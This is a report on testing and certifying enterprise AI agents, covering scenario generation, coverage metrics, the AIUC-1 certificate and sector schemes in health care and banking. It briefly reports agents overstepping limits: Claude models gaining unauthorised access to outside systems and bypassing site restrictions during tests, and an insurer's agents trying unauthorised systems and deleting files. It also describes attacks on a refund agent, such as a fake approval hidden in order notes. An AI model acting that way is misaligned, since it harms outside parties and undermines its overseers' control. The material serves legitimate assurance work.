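The method in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* generates scenarios from an agent's operating envelope and an ontology, a structured description of a field's concepts, roles and rules. It calls for at least two scenarios for each regulation, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a breach. If a rule has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 limit above which US banks must report cash transactions, the generator adds cases above and below it. It also produces calculation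 tasks for each business metric and attacks for each action the agent may perform.

The researchers tried the method in three US fields (financial technology, insurance and health care) and two Vietnamese ones (banking and insurance). They had Claude Sonnet 4 write 60 test suites of 30 scenarios each, varying how much information it received. They checked the suites against 125 requirements from laws and official guidance. They also planted 25 faults in agents and ran the scenarios to see which faults they revealed.

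| What the model received | Requirements covered | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Five user personas and six types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology, with 30% of its rules held back | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology had clearly better coverage than the personas, but its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance. It did not improve fault detection. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models, bringing the total to 5,400 scenarios, and again found the coverage advantage over personas.

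Even the best method missed about half the requirements in a typical suite. In Vietnamese banking, however, two methods missed partly different requirements. Across three suites each, scenarios based on passages of text covered 15 of the 25 requirements, and scenarios based on the structured ontology covered 14. The two methods had 11 requirements in common, so together they covered 18. This partly supports pooling scenarios from several sources, as a shared library does, although some of the gain may come from having twice as many scenarios.

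The evidence isn't independent. One researcher designed both the ontology and the checklist, and founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged all the scenarios, including its own. The platform still uses templates and manual curation, and its developers plan to add the full automatic method later.

Open-source tools already let anyone generate tests of behaviour. With Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, a tester describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then plays the user and simulates the tools, and another scores the conversation. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and generates situations that might bring it out. Anthropic built both mainly to study models, so the retailer's tester would have to add the agent's own instructions and tools. Bloom can generate different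 situations each time, which makes it harder for a builder to tune an agent to the test but also harder for two testers to compare results. The testers could solve this by saving the generated scenarios in a shared library and both running those.

### Different tools and no agreed denominator

A driving scenario recorded near Munich is largely valid near Hamburg, because physics limits how quickly any car can stop and most traffic rules apply nationwide. But no fixed list covers the tools and tasks that agents may have. Another retailer may offer store credit, accept returns for 60 days or use an outside firm for payments, and each new tool creates situations that the library may lack.

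This is a good argument against one library for all agents, but a weaker one against a library for a single kind of work. Almost any agent that pays refunds can encounter a timeout, a duplicate claim or an impostor. Two retailers could find out how much carries over by exchanging scenarios and counting how many apply to the other's agent, and how many reveal faults that agent's existing tests missed.

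Coverage is a harder problem because it is a fraction and testers have not agreed on its denominator. The refund agent's 25 tests can have very different coverage depending on what the tester counts.

| What the tester counts | Possible | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 375 | 375 | 100% |
| Groups of three values | 2,500 | 500 | 20% |
| Full combinations | 15,625 | 25 | 0.16% |

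All these figures are correct, so a coverage figure means little unless the report also gives the denominator. The figures also exclude anything the tester left off the list of what can vary. The list has no row for claims on other orders, so the customer who makes ten false claims is still missing.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* describes two measures of coverage that would also be useful for agents. One compares the scenarios with the operational design domain, and the other compares them with recorded driving data. The retailer could report what share of its envelope's limits have at least one scenario, and what share of last month's real conversations match one. The second figure is especially valuable because it can reveal situations that the people who wrote the envelope never considered.

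The retailer can also use its log to estimate the chance that the next request will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is roughly the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of requests. If 30 kinds each appear once in 10,000 requests, the chance is about 0.3%. The result depends on how finely the retailer divides requests into kinds, and it assumes that customers will keep behaving as they did before.

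### Simulated customers and live websites

Even a well-chosen scenario can mislead if the simulation is wrong. Op den Camp and de Gelder write that test results are useful as evidence only if someone has validated the tools that produced them, including the simulated vehicles and people. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that would require vehicle makers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

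Engineers can check simulated braking against measurements from a track, but they have no comparable way to check a simulated customer. A language model that plays an angry customer may explain the problem more clearly than a real customer would, or give up sooner. A simulated payment tool may always respond immediately. These details may help explain why the Singapore and South Korean institutes got such different results for one model on the same scenarios.

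Replaying real conversations only partly solves the problem. In a recording, the customer's second message responds to the original agent, so it may make no sense if the new agent says something different. A better check is to let the agent work for a few weeks with staff approving every refund, then compare its mistakes with those in the simulation. If the agent gets 1% of simulated requests wrong and 4% of similar real ones, an assessor has good reason to doubt the other simulated results.

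Tests on live systems are more realistic, but an agent's mistakes can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some tests with internet access, including one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Testers therefore need to check that a simulation is isolated from outside systems, rather than rely on what they told the agent.

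Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

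Without live access, testers have to use copies of websites, which go out of date and may lack the forms and restrictions that caused the trouble. Testing is easier for the retailer, because payment companies commonly offer test accounts in which no real money moves. But a test account may never time out after a payment, so the tester might have to simulate that fault separately.

### Learning from incidents and keeping some scenarios secret

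Users can improve a shared library by adding failures that occur in service. The UN's driving regulations require vehicles to record safety-relevant data, which engineers can use to find new scenarios. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a failure that could be added to a library for agents. During a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. A faulty rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

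The bank could share a general version of this fault, "a name loses its accents when passed between systems", without revealing anything about its customers. The retailer could then test whether its refund agent confuses two account holders whose names differ only by an accent.

Incident reports would still be biased. A vehicle crash is hard to miss, but a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses may give up without reporting it. A library based on these reports would therefore tend to contain more failures that cost companies money than failures that cost customers money. Retailers could reduce this bias by having staff check a random sample of refusals.

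A builder could tune an agent to the scenarios already in the library, even if more were added. The library's managers could publish the functional and logical scenarios but keep some concrete ones secret, including the wording of customers' messages. A similar proposal considered by vehicle regulators, and summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors request evidence on scenarios missing from the maker's tests. Assessors could also vary the scenarios the maker had run, including at the edge of the operational design domain or beyond it.

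Test scenarios are harder to keep secret with custom agents, because the tests often run on the deployer's own systems. Once the refund agent has received a secret test message, the retailer can read it in the logs. If the library's managers replace the secret scenarios regularly, two agents tested six months apart may face different ones. Keeping some scenarios from one batch to the next would make results easier to compare, but would also give builders more time to learn them.

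## What does a certificate for an AI agent show?

A certificate for an AI agent states only that the agent meets certain criteria, so a buyer also needs to know what the criteria are, which agent they were applied to and who checked. Most buyers would rather ask for a certificate than compare vendors' tests themselves. A retailer choosing a refund agent, for example, could spend weeks working out whether the vendors' test scenarios and results are comparable.

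The best-developed certificate for agents is AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025 and revises every quarter. Its holders include ElevenLabs (voice agents), Intercom (the customer service agent Fin) and UiPath (office automation software). BlackLine, a financial operations platform, received the certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### The 51 requirements

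AIUC attached the July 2026 release of the standard to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from exceeding its authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent outputs outside the agent's scope |
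| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

Each requirement is a sentence or two long, followed by a list of controls that a company "should" or "may" put in place. For the requirement on unsafe tool use (D003), the company should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call, cap the rate and value of transactions, and log what happens. It may also have a person approve sensitive actions. AIUC's submission lists human approval as supplemental, so a refund agent could earn the certificate even if no person approves large payments. The requirement also doesn't set the size of the cap.

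Some whole requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) and letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent (C009). A buyer could easily miss this. ElevenLabs, for example, tells readers that the safety area covers escalating high-risk outputs to humans, which is true of the standard but not necessarily of every certificate holder. Likewise, AIUC mentions freezing a system as one possible response to a failure, but the certificate alone doesn't establish that customers or staff have a working stop command.

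Six of the 51 requirements call for tests by outside experts at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, invented facts, tool use, and any other risks the vendor has defined. Vendors meet most of the other requirements by showing an auditor their safeguards, policies, plans and records. For the two society requirements, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results, which cover the model but not what the vendor built around it.

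In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society areas, because documents alone can satisfy some of those controls. The July text supports this for society, but less so for safety, where three of the 12 requirements call for outside tests.

None of the 51 requirements mentions agents that refuse refunds customers are legally owed, a fault the UK's consumer regulator warns businesses about. A vendor can add wrongful refusals to its own list of risks, but the requirements don't oblige it to.

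### From scope to certificate for a refund agent

Suppose a software company sells a refund agent to many retailers and wants it certified. The company first defines the scope, which is the agent and set-up that the assessment will cover. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, recommends starting with the agents that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. Following this advice, the company would submit its refund agent before a chatbot that only gives out opening hours.

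AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the requirements. They might find, for example, that the agent has a limit on each refund but none on the total it can refund in an hour. According to Sigman, they also work with the vendor to close such gaps.

Next comes the evidence that the controls exist. AIUC uses a refund agent as an example in its submission, with four kinds of evidence for the requirement on tool use:

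- **D003.1**: the configuration that authorises and checks tool calls.
- **D003.2**: the limits on the rate or value of transactions.
- **D003.3**: the records of tool calls.
- **D003.4**: human approval for sensitive actions, if the vendor has chosen that control.

A settings file and a log show that the vendor built the safeguards, but not that a determined customer can't get around them, so AIUC also attacks the agent. In the test of tool calls (D004.1), the tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. For the refund agent, that could mean posing as a manager who has approved a larger payment, or hiding "refund approved by Finance" in the notes on an order. If the hidden note works, the vendor could change the payment tool to accept approvals only from the finance system, and AIUC would test the agent again.

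Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the attacks as a mixture of more than 5,000 automated scenarios and manual attempts that chain several steps together. Mindgard, which sells such testing, says the scenarios include many versions of the same attack. The number of scenarios therefore overstates the amount of independent evidence, as with the 5,000 trials built from 100 templates.

Finally, the audit firm assesses all the evidence against the requirements and writes a report. Sensiba, another accredited firm, says the report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sigman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, while Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives four to ten. The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the outside tests are repeated at least every three months.

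Between those tests, the vendor itself has to decide which changes need formal approval, name an approver for each (E004) and test those changes internally before release (C002). AIUC lists a new model and a material change to the agent's main instructions as changes that should need approval. For other changes, it gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example threshold. A vendor that adopted this threshold could release a minor change without formal approval even if it lowered the agent's score by 9%.

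If a fault appears at a random time, the next quarterly test is, on average, six and a half weeks away. At 1,000 refunds a week, the agent would process 6,500 refunds before that test, which might still miss the fault. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for a certificate holder that fails a quarterly test. Zeltser sensibly tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

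### What can a buyer compare between two holders?

All holders have been through the same kind of process, but several parts of it differ from one agent to the next.

| Part of the assessment | Common to all holders | Varies between holders |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The wording, within one release | Which ones apply, and which optional ones the company chose |
| Scope | The company has to define one | The agent, tools, data and deployment covered |
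| Risks | General categories, such as harmful outputs | The company's own additions and severity levels |
| Outside tests | At least every three months | The scenarios, and how many |
| Outcome | A certificate valid for 12 months | The failures found on the way, and the repairs |

The tests differ most in the risks they cover. Under requirement C001, each company must write a risk taxonomy, a list of what could go wrong with its agent and how serious each problem would be. Under C012, outside experts then test for the additional high-risk outputs on that list. AIUC calls these risks "customer-defined". One vendor of refund agents might list payments to the wrong account and false claims that a parcel never arrived, while another might list only rude replies. Both could pass C012, but the vendor with the shorter list would have had an easier test.

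Severity levels cause a similar problem. AIUC wants them to suit the company's context and risk tolerance, and suggests that the company block high-severity outputs and flag medium ones for review. If one vendor's own taxonomy puts a false promise of a £200 refund at high severity and another's puts it at medium, the first vendor would block the message and the second might let it through and review it later.

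This flexibility lets AIUC apply one requirement to agents with very different jobs, much as blanks let one test template fit different agents. But a reader who can't see what the vendor wrote in the blanks doesn't know what the agent passed.

The July text also has no numerical pass mark for any of the outside tests, so a buyer can't learn from it whether an agent that gives in to 1% or 5% of attacks would pass. Vendors have to keep records of the tests, results and repairs, but they don't have to publish the results. Under requirement B003, companies must limit public disclosure of technical details to avoid helping attackers. Its examples include system configurations and performance metrics, which are two of the things a buyer would most want to compare. The concern about attackers is reasonable, but a vendor could still show the figures to serious buyers in confidence.

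The first-round attack results would be especially useful. In an invented example, AIUC runs 2,000 scenarios against each of two agents. The first fails 4 and the second fails 60. Both vendors repair every failure, pass a retest and receive the same certificate. If the repairs stopped only those attacks, 500 new scenarios of similar difficulty would produce about one failure in the first agent and 15 in the second. The certificate does not show this difference because AIUC issued it after the repairs.

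The published number of scenarios in a test doesn't show how the agent performed. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an unsigned online reference, lists UiPath's certificate as dating from March 2026 and covering "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios". Even the number of failures would not give a buyer the failure rate in ordinary use, because these are attack tests.

Certificates issued at different times may also be based on different releases of the standard. If UiPath earned its certificate in March, its assessors used an earlier release than the July text, while BlackLine's certificate came four months after that text. The changes between releases can be large; Mindgard says the January 2026 revision altered dozens of requirements and added a large group of controls for voice agents. Two certificates are therefore easiest to compare if they name the same release.

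A buyer can reasonably prefer a certified agent to one whose vendor offers only assurances, because outsiders have attacked the certified agent and examined its safeguards. Certificates alone are not enough to choose between two certified agents, but a buyer with both audit reports could compare them one requirement at a time and check, for example, whether each payment tool enforces its cap in code.

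### A vendor's certificate and a buyer's agent

The vendor usually holds the certificate, but the public deals with the agent as the buyer has configured it. If the assessors examined a refund agent with a £20 limit and a test account, the certificate is weak evidence about the same agent with a £500 limit and access to every customer's order history.

AIUC accepts this point. It recommended that the Financial Stability Board tell banks that certificates held by providers can inform their checks but do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Banks should also validate their own use.

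Some companies that hold or sell the certificate describe it less carefully. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for audit and advisory firms, announced that its certification "validates" that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the British standards and certification company, says the certification helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on the deployment, so a vendor's certificate can't settle the question for a buyer who configures the agent differently.

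A deployer can have its own configuration certified. Sigman describes AIUC-1 as an assessment of specific deployments and suggests it for hospitals, banks and insurers, and for the companies that sell them software. The accounting firm KPMG has had one of its own agents certified. The clinic would learn much more from such a certificate than from one held by the maker of its booking software, because the tests could include the clinic's identity check and its real permissions.

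Certifying each customer's agent separately would take a lot of testing. If a vendor had 500 customers and each wanted its own certificate, outside testers would have to run 2,000 rounds of quarterly tests a year. AIUC-1 has no list price, but Mindgard considers it realistic mainly for large businesses. A small clinic is unlikely to pay for an audit and four rounds of attacks a year on an agent that books appointments.

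It would be cheaper to split the testing between the vendor and the retailer. The vendor's assessors could test the parts that every customer shares, such as whether the payment tool enforces whatever limit it has and whether the agent ignores instructions hidden in order notes. The retailer would then test what it had added, but it would need to know where the vendor's responsibility ends. AIUC-1 has a control for this, a document that divides security duties between the platform and the deployer, but it belongs to an optional requirement (E017). Making it mandatory for vendors would be simple and would probably help buyers more than adding another hundred attack scenarios.

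Until then, the retailer has to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, as Zeltser recommends buyers do. If the scope lists only "the agent", Zeltser thinks the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer will use.

### The critics and AIUC's replies

One of Zeltser's three objections to how AIUC-1 works is that AIUC doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. The July requirements still don't define it. AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board in the same submission, which roughly covers software that pursues a goal set by others and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Adding this definition to the standard would be easy but would solve only part of the problem, because a vendor with five agents could still certify the safest one and put the certificate on its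 home page.

Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, an older type of audit report on service providers. A lenient auditor could do less damage in AIUC's scheme, because AIUC carries out the attacks itself and reviews the auditor's materials before issuing a certificate. But this safeguard depends on AIUC being strict, and the third and most serious objection concerns AIUC's own incentives.

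AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass. Zeltser and Mindgard both cite the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC likewise gains when more companies seek its certificate, and a reputation for failing them could deter applicants.

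According to Sigman, AIUC's staff also help companies fix their gaps before testing them. Testers who have advised on a safeguard may be slower to find fault with it. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, doesn't allow a certifier to provide consultancy to its clients. Some companies certified under AIUC's standard also contributed to it. Mindgard names UiPath and ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice on it. Companies often help write the standards that apply to them, and they know the technology well, but they have a reason to prefer requirements they can already meet.

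AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument. It objects to letting the developers of the most advanced models choose their own safety auditors and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake in the assessment.

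That argument is weaker for AIUC than it first appears, because other companies' capital is at stake. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist, says that traditional insurers hold the risk on their balance sheets. Mindgard explains that AIUC designs and prices the cover and earns commission, some of which may depend on the size of the losses. AIUC would lose income and reputation if certified agents caused many claims, but it would not pay most of them. Commission that rises with sales and falls somewhat with losses would give AIUC a mixed incentive, and outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger without seeing the contracts.

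AIUC gives a better reply in its submission, where it says institutions should be free to use any equivalent method. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC too. If its scenarios all missed the same weakness, such as payments that go through twice after a timeout, every certified refund agent could have it, and buyers would have no second assessment to alert them.

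None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. The critics argue from incentives and the history of other certificates, and AIUC also argues largely from incentives. Both sides could learn more by comparing incidents among certified agents with those among similar uncertified ones. AIUC is well placed to collect part of that evidence through insurance claims, and Kvist expects the company to lose money at first while it gathers data.

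### Other certificates a buyer may see

Vendors often show buyers certificates and audit reports that predate AI agents or cover a different subject. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and processes that govern its use of AI. An accredited certifier can confirm that a vendor assesses risks and assigns responsibilities without testing how its refund agent responds to a request for £51. Sigman and Zeltser both regard ISO/IEC 42001 as a complement to AIUC-1.

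SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over its information systems. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria and began consulting on changes to them in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A SOC 2 report can show the retailer whether the vendor's former employees still have access to customer data, but it isn't designed to show whether a customer can talk the agent into an improper refund.

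UL 3115, from the product-safety company UL Solutions, is for products that contain AI. AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certificates, says UL's certification lasts three years, with annual checks, and that UL can suspend it without notice if the product changes. Those terms suit a device that stays the same after it leaves the factory better than an agent whose instructions change every week.

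| Scheme | What assessors examine | Period | What the retailer learns about a refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Usually three years, with annual checks | The vendor has a process for managing AI risks |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a service's information systems | A date or a past period, often up to a year | The vendor protects the systems and data behind the agent |
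| UL 3115 | A product that contains AI | Three years, with annual checks | The product met UL's criteria in the form assessed |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | 12 months, with tests every three | The agent has certain safeguards, and outsiders have attacked it |

SOC 2 has one advantage over a certificate. In a Type 2 report, the fuller of its two versions, the accountant lists the tests performed on each control and any exceptions found. The vendor can show this report to customers in confidence, so a buyer can see that a control failed and decide whether the failure matters.

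Agents may soon have something similar. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents in October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. If the certification's reports list exceptions, as SOC 2 reports do, a retailer could learn that the refund agent first obeyed a false approval in an order note, and how the vendor fixed this. With reports on two agents, the retailer could begin to compare them.

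## Do sector schemes judge deployments better than general ones?

AIUC-1 has to suit voice agents, customer service agents and office software, so it leaves each vendor to list its own risks and decide how serious they are. A sector scheme, which sets criteria or tests for a single industry, could specify many of those risks and their severity in advance. Every clinic's booking agent could then face the same test for leaks of patient records, whichever vendor supplied it.

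### The argument for sector schemes

Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Deployments in one sector do similar work.
2. When they fail, they cause similar kinds of harm.
3. The same laws apply to them, and those laws settle much of what counts as a failure.
4. A regulator or industry body can collect their incidents and learn which failures are common.
5. Testers can therefore use the same tests and pass marks across the sector and compare the results.

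The most secure of these premises is that deployments in the same sector are subject to the same laws. For example, every US bank must report large cash transactions, so a tester can check an agent at any of them against that rule. The models tested in CXBench also did far worse in health care than in regulated customer service as a whole, which is some evidence that sectors differ enough to need separate treatment.

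The claim that deployments in one sector do similar work is harder to defend. A bank might use one agent to handle disputed card payments and another to assess loan applications. The disputes agent has more in common with the retailer's refund agent than with the loan agent, because it also compares a claim with a record and decides whether to return money. Testers could use many of the same scenarios for the disputes and refund agents, though the bank would have to follow different laws. A deployment's sector is a good guide to its legal duties, but testers can often choose scenarios better by looking at its task.

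The conclusion also holds only if a system that passes at one organisation performs about as well at the next, a condition missing from the list. The best evidence on this comes from health care.

### One clinical tool in different hospitals

Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sells a tool that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the tool gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, the tool missed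 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently, so local conditions may explain only part of the gap. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made a more direct comparison in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a model on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

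The researchers also found a likely reason. A model could tell almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, and about a third of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. A model could therefore score well on the two institutions' combined X-rays partly by recognising where each came from, which would not help it with X-rays from Indiana.

The mix of patients matters even when a tool's accuracy stays the same. Let p be the share of patients with sepsis, s the share of sepsis cases the tool catches, and a the share of other patients for whom it raises an alert. Then:

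share of alerts that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)a)

In Michigan, the tool flagged about 33% of hospital stays with sepsis and about 17% of those without it. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, and roughly one alert in eight was correct. If the tool flagged the same shares elsewhere, about 4% of alerts would be correct at a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis, and about 25% at one where 15% did. If a sector scheme required at least 10% of alerts to be correct, the tool would pass in Michigan but fail at the hospital with the 2% rate.

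In 2022 Epic released a new version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. This is a sensible response to local differences, but each hospital then has a slightly different model that nobody could have tested centrally.

Both of these tools make predictions, whereas an agent takes actions. A booking agent's results might differ between clinics for other reasons, such as the callers' accents, the calendar software or how quickly a receptionist answers calls the agent hands over. A national test could establish that the agent usually keeps patients' records private, but each clinic would still have to confirm that it does so with the clinic's own records and identity check.

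### What health care schemes examine

URAC's Health Care AI Accreditation is one of the first American schemes for AI in health care. People in US health care use "accreditation" for what ISO/IEC would call certification. *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026) describes URAC as an independent non-profit that does no consulting. That avoids one of the conflicts of interest at AIUC, whose staff help companies fix their gaps before testing them.

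Even within one sector, URAC's scheme has to suit organisations that do very different work. URAC offers the accreditation in two versions, one for organisations that use AI in care and one for those that develop it. The first three organisations earned it in August (URAC, 2026), and URAC counted eight by 4 September. They work in pharmacy, online mental health care, independent medical review and care management, among other services, and URAC doesn't describe any of them as a hospital. URAC notes that their uses of AI vary.

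URAC's health AI accreditation assesses how an organisation manages its AI. Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation* reports that the programme evaluates governance, transparency, risk management and continuing oversight. In Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, URAC's president, Griffin, explained that URAC wants to know how an organisation vets, rates and monitors its tools and acts on what it learns, and that this need not involve a large staff.

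The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US health care organisations, has taken a similar approach with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Their *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* guidance, published in September 2025, has seven elements, including a governance structure, data security, quality monitoring and staff training. It also encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents confidentially, which could help provide the shared incident data that the case for sector schemes depends on. The two organisations planned a voluntary certification based on the guidance. Because of the Joint Commission's size, it could reach far more hospitals than URAC's.

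The results from Michigan and Indiana are a good argument for these schemes. If a tool's performance depends on the hospital, an assessor may learn more of lasting value by checking whether the hospital can test its own tools than by testing the tool once somewhere else. However, an organisation with an excellent plan may still have a poor agent. Readers also can't compare the tools, because two clinics with the same accreditation could have booking agents that disclose records at very different rates. The schemes could reduce this problem by making clinics report their local results with the same definitions of a disclosure and an attempt.

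### How banks check their own models

Banks dealt with a similar problem long before AI agents, because each builds or adapts its own statistical models for lending and trading. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), US regulators called for "effective challenge" by people independent of the model's developers, with enough knowledge and authority to be heard. These validators examine the model's theory and data, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

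Bank supervisors have a common pass mark for one type of model. A bank that uses its own model to calculate the capital it needs for trading risk estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, supervisors check how many days' losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days, or about a year.

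| Days above the estimate | Zone | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | None |
| 5–9 | Yellow | More capital, rising with the number of days |
| 10 or more | Red | The largest increase, and doubt about the model |

A correct model would average 2.5 such days. If the days are independent, a correct model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone by chance, and a model whose estimate is exceeded by losses three times as often as it should be has a 13% chance of staying in it. The test is rough, but supervisors can apply it to models that have little in common internally. This is possible because every bank predicts the same quantity and learns the next day whether it was right.

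This is the best example of the sector argument working, but it also shows why the argument is harder to apply to agents. When a bank's disputes agent refuses a claim, the bank doesn't find out the next day whether the claim was genuine. Banks could get closer to the trading test by having staff recheck a random sample of the agent's decisions, using one definition of a wrongful refusal across the sector. Supervisors could then set a common limit on the error rate, though measuring rare errors would take thousands of rechecked decisions.

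### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board consulted on advice for all types of financial institution. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends much of older validation practice to AI. The Board considers it essential to keep testing, evaluation and audit separate from development teams. It also says that several types of assessment for non-AI models can help with AI, and cites guidance from supervisors in the UK, the euro area, Japan, Canada and the US.

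In one of its case studies, a large international bank developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. In the bank's own validation, the new model did not consistently do better, including on the stability of its outputs. The training data also didn't represent the data the model would receive in use. The bank postponed further deployment and kept the old model. An outside certificate based on different data might have missed the problem.

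The Board lets each institution set its own pass marks, preferably before seeing the results, and doesn't propose common ones. It accepts that setting them may be harder for agents, because the tester has to consider whether the agent's steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. The Board calls the 12 practices a "menu" and says they are not intended as an international standard.

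Some of the more advanced banks already "certify" agents internally. They review an agent, approve it for use within defined boundaries, and record its status and permitted scope in an inventory. This isn't certification in ISO/IEC's sense, because the bank is judging its own agent. Another bank would need to see the boundaries and the test results before relying on that approval.

The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. The practices are still voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). DIGIT also describes a case study from the report in which a large life insurer tested its agents' behaviour and found that they could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one tried to delete data files. Reviewing the insurer's policies would probably not have revealed this.

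The final version has stronger advice on agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Since firms choose the triggers, one bank might require approval for payments above £1,000 and another only above £50,000, and both could say they follow the advice.

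In response to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, argued against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026), while AIUC asked for a written assurance conclusion on each high-risk deployment. The industry group has a point, because a rule written for a global bank may make no sense for a small insurer. But the practices leave so much to each firm that following them gives an insurer or regulator little basis for comparing two agents.

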